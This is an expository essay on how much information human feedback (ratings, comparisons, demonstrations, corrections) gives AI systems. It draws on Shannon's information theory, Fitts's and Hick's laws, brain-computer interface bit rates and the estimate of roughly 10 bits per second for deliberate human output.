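# The bandwidth of human feedback to AI systems

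## What counts as information in human feedback

Human feedback is one of the main ways developers get AI systems to behave as people want. A person responds to a system's output with a score, a choice, an example or an edit, and the developers train the system on that response. Here, a *rater* is anyone who gives such feedback, and the *target* is whatever the rater wants from the system. In a typical task, a rater reads two answers that a chatbot has written to the same question and, after about a minute, clicks on the better one. The question is how much the system learns from that minute of the rater's time.

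When a rater clicks on the better of two answers, the click seems to carry one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. But the system may learn much less than that. The rater may have misread an answer and clicked on the one they would like less on reflection. Or the system may have already predicted the click correctly, in which case the rater's time was largely wasted. Information theory, the mathematics engineers use to calculate how much a telephone line can carry, provides a way to distinguish these possibilities and quantify them.

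### Four kinds of feedback

A *rating* is a judgement of a single output, such as a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer. A *comparison* is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, like the click above. A *demonstration* is an example of the desired behaviour, such as a rater writing the answer that the chatbot should have given. In a *correction*, the rater changes the system's behaviour or output, for example by striking a false sentence from an answer or pushing a robot's arm away from a glass. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call feedback evaluative when the rater tells the system how well it is doing, and instructive when the rater tells it what to do. Ratings and comparisons are evaluative, while demonstrations and corrections are instructive.

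Developers can train a system to imitate demonstrations directly. Ratings and comparisons usually take a longer route, through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out behaviour and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. That process needs far more scores than people can supply. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round the shortage with a *reward model*, a model trained on human judgements to predict how a rater would score an output. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent and asked which clip was better. The reward model assigns each clip a number r, and the two numbers fix the predicted chance that the rater picks clip A:

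P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal numbers give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards behaviour with a high predicted reward, while people keep making new comparisons.

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) recounts a formalism by Jeon and colleagues that treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which is what information theory measures. The formalism covers all four kinds of feedback, even though they look very different to the person giving them. In a comparison the rater chooses from two options, while in a demonstration the rater chooses from all the answers they could have written.

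### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, founded the theory by setting meaning aside. For the engineer, he argued, what matters about a message is that the sender selected it from a set of possible messages. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty about the selection before the message arrives. If the options have probabilities p, the entropy in bits is

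H = −Σ p log₂ p

A choice between two equally likely options carries 1 bit of information, and a choice among four carries 2 bits. Uneven odds reduce the amount. For four letters with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, Shannon gets 1.75 bits per letter. If raters give a thumbs-up to nine answers in ten, each rating has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, although a computer still needs a whole binary digit to store it.

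*Mutual information* is how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. It equals the uncertainty about X beforehand minus the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, and noise flips one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second. Subtracting the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. On a line of pure noise, half the symbols are still correct by chance, so counting correct symbols would give 500 bits a second when the true rate is zero. By the same calculation, a rater whose choices agree with the target nine times in ten delivers about 0.53 bits per comparison, well below 0.9.

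*Capacity* is the most information a channel can carry per use or per second. A teleprinter with 32 symbols has a capacity of 5 bits per symbol, whether or not anyone sends messages that fill it. Venkataramanan (2015) explains in *4F5*, a set of Cambridge lecture notes, that a good enough code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below capacity, but no code can do so above it. Such codes spread each message over a long block of symbols. Raters don't do this when they click through a queue of answers, so one would expect their *throughput*, the information they get across per second after subtracting errors, to fall short of capacity. Soukoreff and MacKenzie (2009) include such a shortfall in their account of human performance, *An Informatic Rationale for the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off*, proposing that people who work faster than their capacity lose more information than Shannon's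 theorem requires.

### From the output to the update

Information can be lost at any step between the target and the trained system. The rater perceives the output, judges it, and responds by hand or voice. The learner, meaning the reward model and the system trained with it, then updates on the recorded response. A rater may skim past an error, or reach the right judgement and press the wrong button. A recorded response can also go unused, as when Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as impossible to compare, then left those answers out of the training data.

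What is lost at one step stays lost. This is the *data-processing inequality*. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that the three form a one-way chain X → Y → Z. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Xie, in *Lecture 4*, of a university course, proves it in two lines, by counting in two ways the information that Y and Z together hold about X:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Once Y is known, Z provides no further information about X, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

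Information about the target passes first to the rater's judgement and then to the click. No later step can add information about the target, so the whole chain carries no more than its narrowest step. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses this two-step structure, from target to judgement and from judgement to signal. Suppose a rater's judgement matches the target in 90% of comparisons and the click matches the judgement in 99%. Alone, the judgement step passes 0.53 bits and the clicking step 0.92, but together they pass 0.51. Eliminating click errors would raise the combined figure only to 0.53, whereas halving judgement errors would raise it to 0.68.

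The inequality also applies to everything computed from the rater's answers. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the work by Christiano and colleagues, describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The reward model guided all of the robot's practice, which lasted about 70 simulated hours. The model's scores for that practice contain no more information about what the rater wanted than the 900 answers did, apart from whatever the designers had built in. Designers can build in more than they intend. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual rule of ending an episode when the robot falls over, because it reveals part of the task and they wanted human feedback to be the only guidance.

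The inequality holds for one-way chains, but training often runs in a loop, because raters judge behaviour that their own earlier answers have shaped. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives a small counterexample in which events are pure noise and a person's only action is to report whether the first event matched their goal. The report depends on both the event and the goal, so goal, action and event do not form a one-way chain. Similarly, a click on "left" gives information about the target only when the learner pairs it with the two answers that were on the screen. For a single click, one can take the two answers as given and measure the information the click adds. For a long exchange, the paper uses directed information, a relative of mutual information that accounts for the order of events.

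Collecting feedback during training is still useful because it lets raters respond to behaviour once it appears, although it does not make any single answer carry more information. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, agents playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys.

The other condition concerns computing power, because mutual information ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to a reader who cannot break the code. Processing can therefore help a learner with limited computing power. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that such a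 learner can even gain new structure from computation alone. Their main example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of the game, with no human data.

This probably does not loosen the limit on learning a target. The rules of a board game define winning, and computation works out their consequences. Nothing comparable determines which of two honest, competent answers a particular rater prefers. A learner can guess from what it has learned about other people, but if that is not enough to determine the rater's preference, more computation will not help.

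### Recorded bits, bits about the target and new bits

OpenAI's post describes the backflip as the product of "900 bits of feedback". This is a count of *recorded bits*, the size of the signal that the interface stored, and it is approximate because raters could also declare a tie. The signal carries less information about the target if raters sometimes make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed in their reward model that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so one answer in twenty is wrong even when the better clip is obvious. On that assumption, an answer of left or right carries at most 0.71 *bits about the target*, and 900 answers carry at most about 640. The real figure must be lower, because the better clip will have been less obvious in many pairs.

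Recorded bits can also be about something other than the target. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) measure how many bits of a dataset's labels a given model can predict from a given feature. They tested a well-known set of sentence pairs, labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. The full text gave their model 0.97 bits about the label, and the words shared by the two sentences gave 0.29 bits alone, though shared words should reveal very little about whether one sentence follows from the other. They also found that, in preference data for chatbots, the difference in length between two responses is a common artefact of the same sort. Length is part of the target if people really want longer answers, but the bits about it are waste if tired raters choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, without reading it closely.

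Then there are the *new bits*, those that the learner did not already have. Shannon pointed out that nobody needs a channel to send the digits of pi, because the receiver can compute them. A comparison whose result the reward model can already predict is in the same position. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the standard measure:

new bits = (entropy of the answer, given everything learned so far) − (average entropy of the answer under each candidate reward function)

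When a learner has two equally plausible reward functions, a human's answer provides 0.71 bits of new information if one function predicts "left" with 95% confidence and the other predicts "right" with 95% confidence. The answer provides no information if both predict "left" with 95% confidence. It also provides none if both give each option a 50% chance, because although the answer is then as unpredictable as it could be, all of that unpredictability is noise.

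*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) notes that a comparison gives at most 1 bit of information and that this gain should shrink as the learner improves. This is why researchers try to choose questions well, but in practice the learner has to estimate its own uncertainty and can do it badly. Christiano and colleagues picked the pairs for which predictions varied most across several copies of their reward model, and on some tasks this did worse than picking at random.

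The three counts can differ widely for a single click. If raters like the one comparing the two chatbot answers match the target nine times in ten, the click is 1 recorded bit and carries 0.53 bits about the target. If the learner was already 95% sure which answer fitted the target better, the click gives it only 0.12 new bits.

### Per judgement, per second of attention, per second of clock time

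Bits per judgement is the easiest rate to calculate but the least informative about how much human time the feedback takes, since a judgement can take a second or an afternoon. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues needed 3 to 5 seconds for an average pair of clips, or 0.2 to 0.33 recorded bits per second of attention. The chatbot rater, at a minute per click, provides 0.017 recorded bits per second or, on the assumptions above, 0.002 new bits per second.

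Which kind of feedback is most informative can depend on whether information is measured per comparison or per second of human time. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what they were looking at, while for longer clips the time grew roughly in line with length. The longest clips would be best per comparison, but the team chose the shortest clips for which viewing time had begun to grow with length, which makes sense if people's time is the scarce resource.

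*Clock time* includes the time when nobody is judging. For the Atari video games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours of human labour, while a training run took about a day. That is 0.28 recorded bits per second of attention and 0.06 per second of clock time. Part of the gap was deliberate, since they asked for comparisons less and less often as training went on.

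Getting more information from each answer can reduce the number of answers a person gives per hour. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes systems that compute, before each question, which pair of behaviours would yield the most information about the reward function. Each answer then provides more information, but the person has to wait for the computation, and the questions must come one at a time because each depends on the previous answers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the rater can do something else while waiting.

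## Measuring throughput with pointing and choice tasks

A rate such as the 0.28 recorded bits per second for the Atari comparisons comes from dividing the number of answers by the time people spent on them. Nobody could count the wrong answers, because only the raters knew what they wanted. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured information rates with simpler tasks, in which the experimenter sets the correct response and can count every mistake. These tasks mostly measure the last human step in the chain from target to click, in which a person who already knows what to select selects it.

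### Fitts's tapping experiments

The best-known pointing task comes from the psychologist Paul Fitts. In *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System in Controlling the Amplitude of Movement* (1954), he asked 16 students to tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus, scoring as many hits as they could in 15 seconds. The plates were 0.25 to 2 inches wide, and their centres were 2 to 16 inches apart. Extra plates on either side of each target recorded taps that fell short or went too far.

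Fitts wanted to express in bits how much control each movement needed. A person who repeats a movement never lands in exactly the same place, and Fitts treated this scatter like noise on a telephone line. If a movement has to end within a width W, one can divide the range of possible movements into bands of width W, and the person has to hit the right band. Fitts set the range at 2A, where A is the distance to the centre of the plate, so that it ran from the starting point to a point equally far beyond the plate. The *index of difficulty* is the number of bits needed to single out one band:

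ID = log₂(2A/W)

Moving the plate twice as far away, or making it half as wide, adds 1 bit. Dividing the index by the average time per movement gives throughput in bits per second. Fitts predicted that throughput would stay roughly constant, because people would slow down on harder movements by about the right amount. Four of his 16 combinations of distance and width show how far he was right:

| Distance (inches) | Width (inches) | Difficulty (bits) | Time per tap (seconds) | Throughput (bits per second) |
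|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.180 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.260 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.469 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.731 | 9.6 |

The average over all 16 combinations was 10.1 bits per second, and only the easiest task, in which the two plates touched, was far below it. A stylus 16 times as heavy reduced the average only to about 9.6. Fitts inferred that the limit lay in how the nervous system organises a movement, since muscle strength seemed to matter little. In two other experiments, people moved washers from one pin to another and pins from one hole to another. They reached 7.5 to 10.4 bits per second with the washers and 8.9 to 12.6 with the pins. Fitts put the best performance across the tasks at about 10 to 12 bits per second.

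These figures describe an arm moving back and forth. Fitts's index covers only the distance of a movement, ignoring its direction and whatever the fingers do to grip an object. He expected fingers to have higher throughput than arms, and MacKenzie's *Fitts' Law as a Research and Design Tool in Human-Computer Interaction* (1992) describes a later study in which throughput was highest for the finger, lower for the wrist and lowest for the arm. The method also measures one movement at a time, which is one reason *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More* (2011) concludes that it underestimates the capacity of the motor system as a whole. An estimate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour in general is based on different evidence.

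### One movement, two formulas

Researchers who study computer interfaces mostly use a different index. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, a handbook chapter, sets out the version he introduced in 1989:

ID = log₂(A/W + 1)

The new version copies Shannon's Theorem 17, which gives the capacity C of a noisy line from its bandwidth B, its signal power S and its noise power N:

C = B log₂(S/N + 1)

In the analogy, the distance of a movement corresponds to the signal and the width of the target area corresponds to the noise. MacKenzie argues that Fitts relied on an approximation to this theorem that holds only when the signal is much stronger than the noise, whereas the two were equal in Fitts's easiest task. The new index also avoids the negative number of bits that Fitts's formula gives for a movement shorter than half the width of the target area.

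Suppose a pointer is 192 pixels from the centre of a button 12 pixels wide. Fitts's formula gives log₂(32), or 5.0 bits, and MacKenzie's gives log₂(17), or 4.1 bits. This gap approaches one bit as the movement gets longer or the button gets smaller. If the movement takes 0.8 seconds, the person's throughput is 6.3 bits per second by Fitts's formula and 5.1 by MacKenzie's. Fitts admitted that his choice of range was arbitrary and that other, perhaps equally reasonable, assumptions would have given higher values. Throughput figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same formula.

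### How researchers measure throughput today

The main reason for having a standard is to make figures comparable. ISO 9241, an international standard on the ergonomics of computer systems, includes a version of Fitts's task in its part on pointing devices. The screen shows a ring of circles with one highlighted. The participant clicks on it, the highlight jumps to a circle on the opposite side, and so on around the ring. For each click, the computer records where the movement started, where the centre of the circle was, where the click landed and how long the movement took.

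The researcher then replaces the width of the circles with an *effective width* based on where the clicks landed. This is 4.133 times the standard deviation of the distances by which clicks landed short of or past the centre, measured along the line of movement. The constant comes from information theory: clicks tend to scatter in a bell curve, and a bell curve with standard deviation σ has the same entropy as an even spread over a band 4.133σ wide. About 96% of the clicks fall inside that band, so the effective width equals the real width for a person who misses 4% of the time. People who miss less often have a narrower effective width and therefore more bits. In MacKenzie's example, a person misses a 5-centimetre target only 2% of the time, so its effective width is about 4.4 centimetres.

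The researcher also replaces the nominal distance with the average distance that the participant really covered. Otherwise people could inflate their scores by stopping short every time. Throughput is then

TP = log₂(Aₑ/Wₑ + 1) / MT

where Aₑ and Wₑ are the effective distance and width and MT is the average movement time. Suppose that a participant covers the full 192 pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 pixels, and takes 0.85 seconds per click. The effective width is 14.5 pixels, the effective difficulty is 3.8 bits, and the throughput is 4.5 bits per second. MacKenzie insists on doing this separately for each unbroken run of clicks by one person and averaging the results at the end, because pooling everyone's clicks first is likely to bias the figure. The method remains in use: *The Midas Touch in Gaze vs. Hand Pointing* (2026) applies the same formula and the same constant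 to a comparison of eye and hand.

An older way of getting a single figure is to test people at several levels of difficulty and fit a straight line to their times:

MT = a + b × ID

The slope b is the extra time each bit takes, and its reciprocal, 1/b, is a rate in bits per second. The intercept a covers anything that takes the same time at every difficulty, such as pressing the button. When the intercept is small, the two methods give nearly the same rate. For Fitts's tapping data, a is 13 milliseconds and b is 95 milliseconds per bit, which gives 10.6 bits per second, compared with his own figure of 10.1. The rates can differ more for a mouse. Gori and Rioul (2018), in *A Kinematic Information-Theoretic Transmission Scheme for Goal-Directed Movements*, fitted a line to data from 12 people repeating Fitts's task with a mouse and got an intercept of 0.13 seconds and a slope of 0.17 seconds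 per bit. The slope gives 5.9 bits per second, but a 4-bit movement on that line takes 0.81 seconds, which is 4.9 bits per second. Dividing by the whole time seems better for human feedback, because the intercept is also part of the rater's time.

A mouse typically scores between 3.7 and 4.9 bits per second by the standard's method. MacKenzie found a higher figure for touch, an average of 6.85 bits per second across 16 people who made 19,200 taps in all on a smartphone screen. The average was 7.4 for tapping from side to side and 6.3 for tapping around a ring. He attributes the advantage to touching the screen directly, with no cursor to steer and no button to press. The mouse figures come from separate experiments, because the phone did not support a mouse, and individual averages on the phone ranged from 4.8 to 9.4. Input with the lips gives about 1 bit per second. The same test can measure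 how much throughput falls when the cursor lags behind the hand, or when the user has to find the target area by touch or sound.

Differences in throughput between studies can come partly from method. When MacKenzie recalculated Fitts's tapping results using his own formula and effective widths, throughput fell from 10.1 to 9.0 bits per second.

### Choice reaction time

Pointing tasks measure how fast people can carry out a selection they have already made. Another line of experiments measures how long it takes to pick the right response in the first place. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick put people in front of ten lamps, each paired with a key under a different finger. A lamp lit up every five seconds, and the person pressed the matching key. Reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps in use:

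T = b log₂(n + 1)

The extra 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about whether to respond at all. Going from one lamp to three adds 1 bit, as does going from three to seven, so both steps should add the same delay even though the second adds twice as many lamps.

A year later Ray Hyman made some lights more frequent than others, which reduces the entropy without changing the number of options. He found that reaction time rose in a straight line with the information transmitted. The general form, the *Hick-Hyman law*, is therefore

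T = a + bH

where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. As with pointing, 1/b is a rate in bits per second. Fitts compared his tapping results with another experiment in which people pressed keys in response to flashing lights, and found the rates similar, with tapping slightly faster.

The slope b varies with practice and with how naturally the response fits the signal, and it can be close to zero when people name familiar things aloud. The law fails when people have to search for an option. In a randomly ordered menu, for example, the time grows in proportion to the length of the list. When a rater compares two answers, the law applies to the easy choice between two familiar buttons once the rater has decided which answer is better. It doesn't apply to reading and judging the answers, which takes most of the rater's time.

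### The bit rate of a brain-computer interface

A brain-computer interface lets a person select letters or commands through recorded brain activity, without moving. Such systems make many mistakes, so their developers usually report a bit rate that combines the number of options N, the accuracy P and the time per selection T:

bit rate = [log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(N − 1))] / T

The term log₂ N is the entropy of a choice among N equally likely options. The other two terms subtract the uncertainty that mistakes leave about what the person meant. The three terms sum to the mutual information between what the person meant and what the system selected, if all the options are equally likely and a mistake is equally likely to land on any of the wrong ones.

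A spelling system with 36 characters, 90% accuracy and 10 seconds per selection has a throughput of 0.42 bits per second. The entropy of each selection is 5.17 bits, and mistakes remove 0.98, leaving 4.19 bits every 10 seconds. Multiplying 5.17 by 90% would give 4.65 bits, which is too high, just as the same shortcut overestimates the capacity of Shannon's noisy line. The formula gives zero when accuracy is at chance level.

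Real spelling breaks both assumptions. Some letters are far more common than others, so a selection tends to carry less information than the formula gives. Mistakes may also cluster on neighbouring characters, which would make the formula underestimate the information, because a clustered mistake still rules out more of the alternatives.

With two options and 90% accuracy, the formula gives the same 0.53 bits as for a rater's comparison, or about 0.009 bits per second at one click per minute. This measure suits human feedback better than the index of difficulty because it counts only the options the system can tell apart. However, it requires knowing the accuracy, P. An experimenter can measure P by giving a volunteer a word to spell and checking the result, but a rater's choices can't be checked this way because nobody can look up what the rater really prefers.

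### The dispute over Fitts's law and information theory

Researchers dispute whether the bits in a pointing task are information in Shannon's sense. In *The Fitts' Law Filter Bubble*, Drewes (2023) accepts that Fitts's formula predicts pointing times well enough for designing buttons and menus, but criticizes the use of Shannon's Theorem 17, especially the new index that MacKenzie built on it.

One objection is that the theorem gives a rate in bits per second, while the index of difficulty does not include time. *Interactive Inference* (2025) notes a similar mismatch: Shannon's equation describes capacity, while the equations for human performance predict time. MacKenzie (1992) answers the objection by matching throughput to capacity, the index to the logarithm alone, and movement time to one divided by the bandwidth. This makes the units consistent, but the match remains an analogy because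 nothing in it shows that an arm has a bandwidth in the relevant sense.

Drewes also argues that a channel, in Shannon's sense, is only the medium that carries a signal, such as a pair of wires. A cable with a computer in the middle is not a channel, because the computer adds its own memory and power, and Drewes thinks the same holds for nerves with a brain in between. Oddly, MacKenzie's formula still gives 0.58 bits when the pointer has reached the edge of the target and the task is over, whereas Fitts's gives 0. It is also unclear whether throughput is a property of the person or the device, since Fitts was trying to measure a limit of the human nervous system and the ISO standard uses it to compare mice with trackballs.

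Drewes is mostly right that Fitts got his index of difficulty by counting distinguishable distances and that MacKenzie made Shannon's Theorem 17 central. But Fitts did quote the theorem in a footnote and called his reasoning consistent with it.

A stronger reason for doubt, in my reader's place, would be that the logarithm appears without any information theory.

MacKenzie presents a derivation that goes back to Crossman and Goodeve, in which a person approaches the target in a series of corrections. Each correction takes the same time t and leaves the same fraction p of the remaining distance, so after n corrections the distance left is pⁿA. The movement ends when this is at most W/2, and solving for n gives a time proportional to log₂(2A/W), which is Fitts's formula. With t at 290 milliseconds and p at 7%, both within the range of laboratory estimates, the rate is 13.2 "bits" per second,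 close to Fitts's result. The model is imperfect, since real movements often contain only one correction and people sometimes miss. But it shows that a good fit to Fitts's law is not by itself evidence that anything is being transmitted.

Others had tried to repair the theory before Drewes's paper appeared. Gori, Rioul and Guiard (2018), in *Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff*, also find the usual account unsatisfactory because it has no explicit model of who sends what to whom and confuses capacity with average throughput. Their model treats pointing as a choice among positions, an idea Beaudoin Lafon (2023) explains in seminar slides under the heading "Aiming is choosing". A distance D has room for 1 + D/W positions spaced W apart, counting both ends. If each is equally likely, the entropy of the choice is log₂(1 + D/W), which is MacKenzie's index derived without Theorem 17. The example of the 12-pixel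 button has 17 positions, which gives 4.1 bits.

*To Miss is Human* treats a miss as an erasure, a symbol that arrives blank and conveys nothing. If a fraction ε of the movements miss, the information per movement is (1 − ε) × ID, so 4% misses reduce 4.1 bits to 3.9. This is reasonable for a click on an empty part of the screen, where the computer can detect the miss. A click on the wrong button loses more information. If the same 4% of movements selected one of the other 16 positions, the formula for brain-computer interfaces would give 3.7 bits.

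Drewes rejects this work as more of the same, and complains that it turns criticisms first aimed at MacKenzie against Fitts. But counting positions avoids the objection about time, because entropy doesn't involve time either. It is less help with the odd result at the edge of the target area, where the formula implies a choice among one and a half positions.

Gori and Rioul address the objection about the brain with a model that includes feedback. They studied how the position of the hand varies over many repetitions of the same movement. The spread grows at first, as the hand covers most of the distance, then shrinks as the person corrects the error by eye. They model this second phase as communication from the brain to the limb over a noisy channel. The brain sends the remaining error, noise distorts it, and the limb moves by the best estimate of it. The person then sees the error that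 is left, and the brain scales it up and sends it again. The scheme needs no memory, because the limb stays where it is between corrections. It comes from the information theorist Peter Elias.

In the model, each round shrinks the spread by the same factor, and each halving of the spread takes 1 bit. The data fit this fairly well. For the 12 people using a mouse, the rate was between 6 and 7 bits per second at every size of target area except the largest, so the spread halved about every sixth of a second. These are bits about the position of a hand, and interpreted this way, the use of information theory seems sound. But the model leaves out the first phase of the movement, and Drewes's question of whether the rate is a property of the person or the device remains open.

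### Trading speed for accuracy

If throughput measures a fixed human limit, it should stay the same whether people hurry or take care. Effective width is meant to keep it constant by lowering the score of people who are fast and sloppy and raising the score of people who are slow and precise. Batmaz and Stuerzlinger calculate in *Effective Throughput Analysis of Different Task Execution Strategies for Mid-Air Fitts' Tasks* that someone who takes 20% longer must reduce the spread of their clicks by about 40% to keep the same throughput.

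Evidence is mixed on whether people keep throughput constant when told to favor speed or accuracy. Batmaz and Stuerzlinger report that MacKenzie and Isokoski found constant throughput in an experiment with 18 people, though at only one level of difficulty, while two studies by Guiard, Olafsdottir and their colleagues found that it changed with the instructions. In Batmaz and Stuerzlinger's own virtual reality experiment, 18 people selected spheres in mid-air with a hand-held controller, and throughput was clearly highest when they tried to be as fast as possible. Controller jitter may partly explain this, since it limits how much precision people can gain by being careful.

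The movement times explain the result. According to the lines Batmaz and Stuerzlinger fitted, a 3-bit movement took about 0.55 seconds when people went as fast as possible and about 2.5 seconds when they went as precisely as possible. To keep throughput constant, the careful movements would have needed more than four times as many effective bits. For a movement that starts at 3 bits, people would have to reduce the spread of their endpoints by a factor of more than a thousand, which is not physically possible.

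Gori and Rioul, by contrast, found no significant effect of instructions on their own measure of rate. In their second set of data, 16 people moved a stylus to a line under five instructions, from maximum speed to maximum accuracy, and the average rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.4 bits per second. *A feedback information-theoretic transmission scheme* (2020), the published version of the model, concludes that each person's capacity is fixed and that greater accuracy takes longer. The evidence is weak at the fast end, because hurried movements contain hardly any correction phase and the estimates for them varied about four times as much as those for the most careful ones. The two findings are also compatible. Gori and Rioul measure only how fast the error shrinks while it is shrinking, whereas the standard's throughput divides by the duration of the whole movement, including any time people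 spend hovering once they are as close as they can get. The whole movement determines how much a person gets across per second, and throughput measured over it seems to depend on the instructions. Batmaz and Stuerzlinger reasonably ask researchers to report which instructions they gave.

### Movement bits and preference bits

Suppose a rater clicks the 12-pixel button, 192 pixels from the pointer, to say that the left-hand answer is better. The movement has a difficulty of 4.1 bits, but the interface offers only two answers, so the click conveys at most 1 bit about the rater's preference. The rest of the 4.1 bits concern the button's position, which the program had already set when it drew the button.

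At a typical mouse throughput of 4.5 bits per second, the movement takes about 0.9 seconds. If a rater spends a minute on each pair of answers, even a perfect pointing device would save less than 2% of the time. A designer could get more bits from each movement by replacing the two buttons with a 17-position scale, but the extra bits would be about the target only if the rater could judge finely enough to use all the positions. Making both buttons half as wide would turn each click into a 5-bit movement and slow the rater down, but the click would still convey at most 1 bit about which answer the rater prefers.

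## The speed limit on deliberate human output

A rater who types or speaks can choose among far more messages than one who clicks on one of two buttons, but how much they can convey depends on how fast people can turn choices into action. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that rate at about 10 bits per second, based on evidence ranging from laboratory experiments of the 1950s to world records in memory sports.

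### From keystrokes to bits

Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a handwritten manuscript at 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.75 bits and the typist would produce 48 bits per second. But English is very predictable, and anyone who reads "thank you very mu" can supply the rest. Shannon later studied printed English and put its entropy at about 1 bit per character, so

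throughput = 10 characters per second × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Typists depend on the predictability of prose, and they slow down sharply when they type random letters. If only finger speed limited them, they should type random letters about as fast as prose. Some of the slowdown may come from unfamiliar finger movements, though, since typists have practised the movements for common words.

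The same method works wherever one can count the options. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the competitor has to take in 65 bits. One record holder did so in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list these rates:

| Activity | Bits per second | Basis |
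|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 1,467 digits after 5 minutes of study |
| Pressing a key to match a light | about 5 | Hick's and Hyman's reaction times |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 | Possible placements of each piece |
| StarCraft, top players | 10 | Key presses, at 1 bit each |
| Typing English | 10 | 120 words per minute |
| Laboratory movement tasks | 10–12 | Fitts's experiments |
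| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds |
| Listening to English | about 13 | 160 words per minute |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 7 to 9 letters per glance |
| Recognising drawings | 30–50 | Two objects named after half a second |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 | Speech rate times information density |

Some of these figures are shaky. The drawings figure depends on the assumption that people pick each name from 1,000 equally likely nouns. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow up to 36 placements per piece and three or four pieces per second. That works out to between 16 and 21 bits per second, well above the 7 they list. They call many of their numbers rough estimates. Since the table also runs from 5 to 50, "10 bits per second" is best read as an order of magnitude.

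The table gives two rates for speech, 39 and 13 bits per second. The higher rate comes from recordings in 17 languages. It hardly varies between them because faster languages carry fewer bits per syllable (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*). Zheng and Meister object that this rate still includes much of the redundancy in language. Their method gives the lower rate, for a narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words per minute. The lower rate seems the better guide for spoken feedback, because a language model given the context can predict much of what a rater will say.

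### What the estimate counts

The entropy of someone's behaviour depends on how finely one measures it. A typist's keystrokes would yield many more bits if one recorded the force and exact duration of each. Zheng and Meister avoid this problem by fixing a task and counting only the choices that change its outcome. Striking a different key changes the text, but holding the same key a millisecond longer does not, so they treat the extra millisecond as noise. Formally, the rate is the mutual information between the person's actions and their context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. If the person makes no mistakes, the context fully determines their actions, so the rate is the entropy of those actions.

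This count treats turning one face of a cube only as the choice of that turn, though the movement takes finely timed work by many muscles. It also excludes sensory input. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times as much as the person uses. They also exclude activities such as dancing, for which nobody can say what a correct performance would be.

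The typist's 10 bits per second are about the manuscript, and the typist needs no opinion of it. A rater who types equally fast records bits at the same rate, but only some of them will be about the target. The figures are also close to peak rates. Zheng and Meister say that people reach capacity only under special conditions, such as professional typing or competition.

Even so, a comparison uses far less than this limit. At 10 bits per second a person could express 600 bits in a minute, but a rater who clicks once a minute conveys at most one. The rater probably spends most of that minute reading. Two 150-word answers together contain about 1,500 characters, or over a thousand bits of text, and take 33 to 54 seconds to read at the rates in the table.

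### Objections to the estimate

The main published objection is that the estimate ignores most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski raised it in a 2025 Comment in *Nature Neuroscience*. In Xie and Alanwar's summary, they accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which in their view occupies most neurons and carries most of a person's throughput. Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

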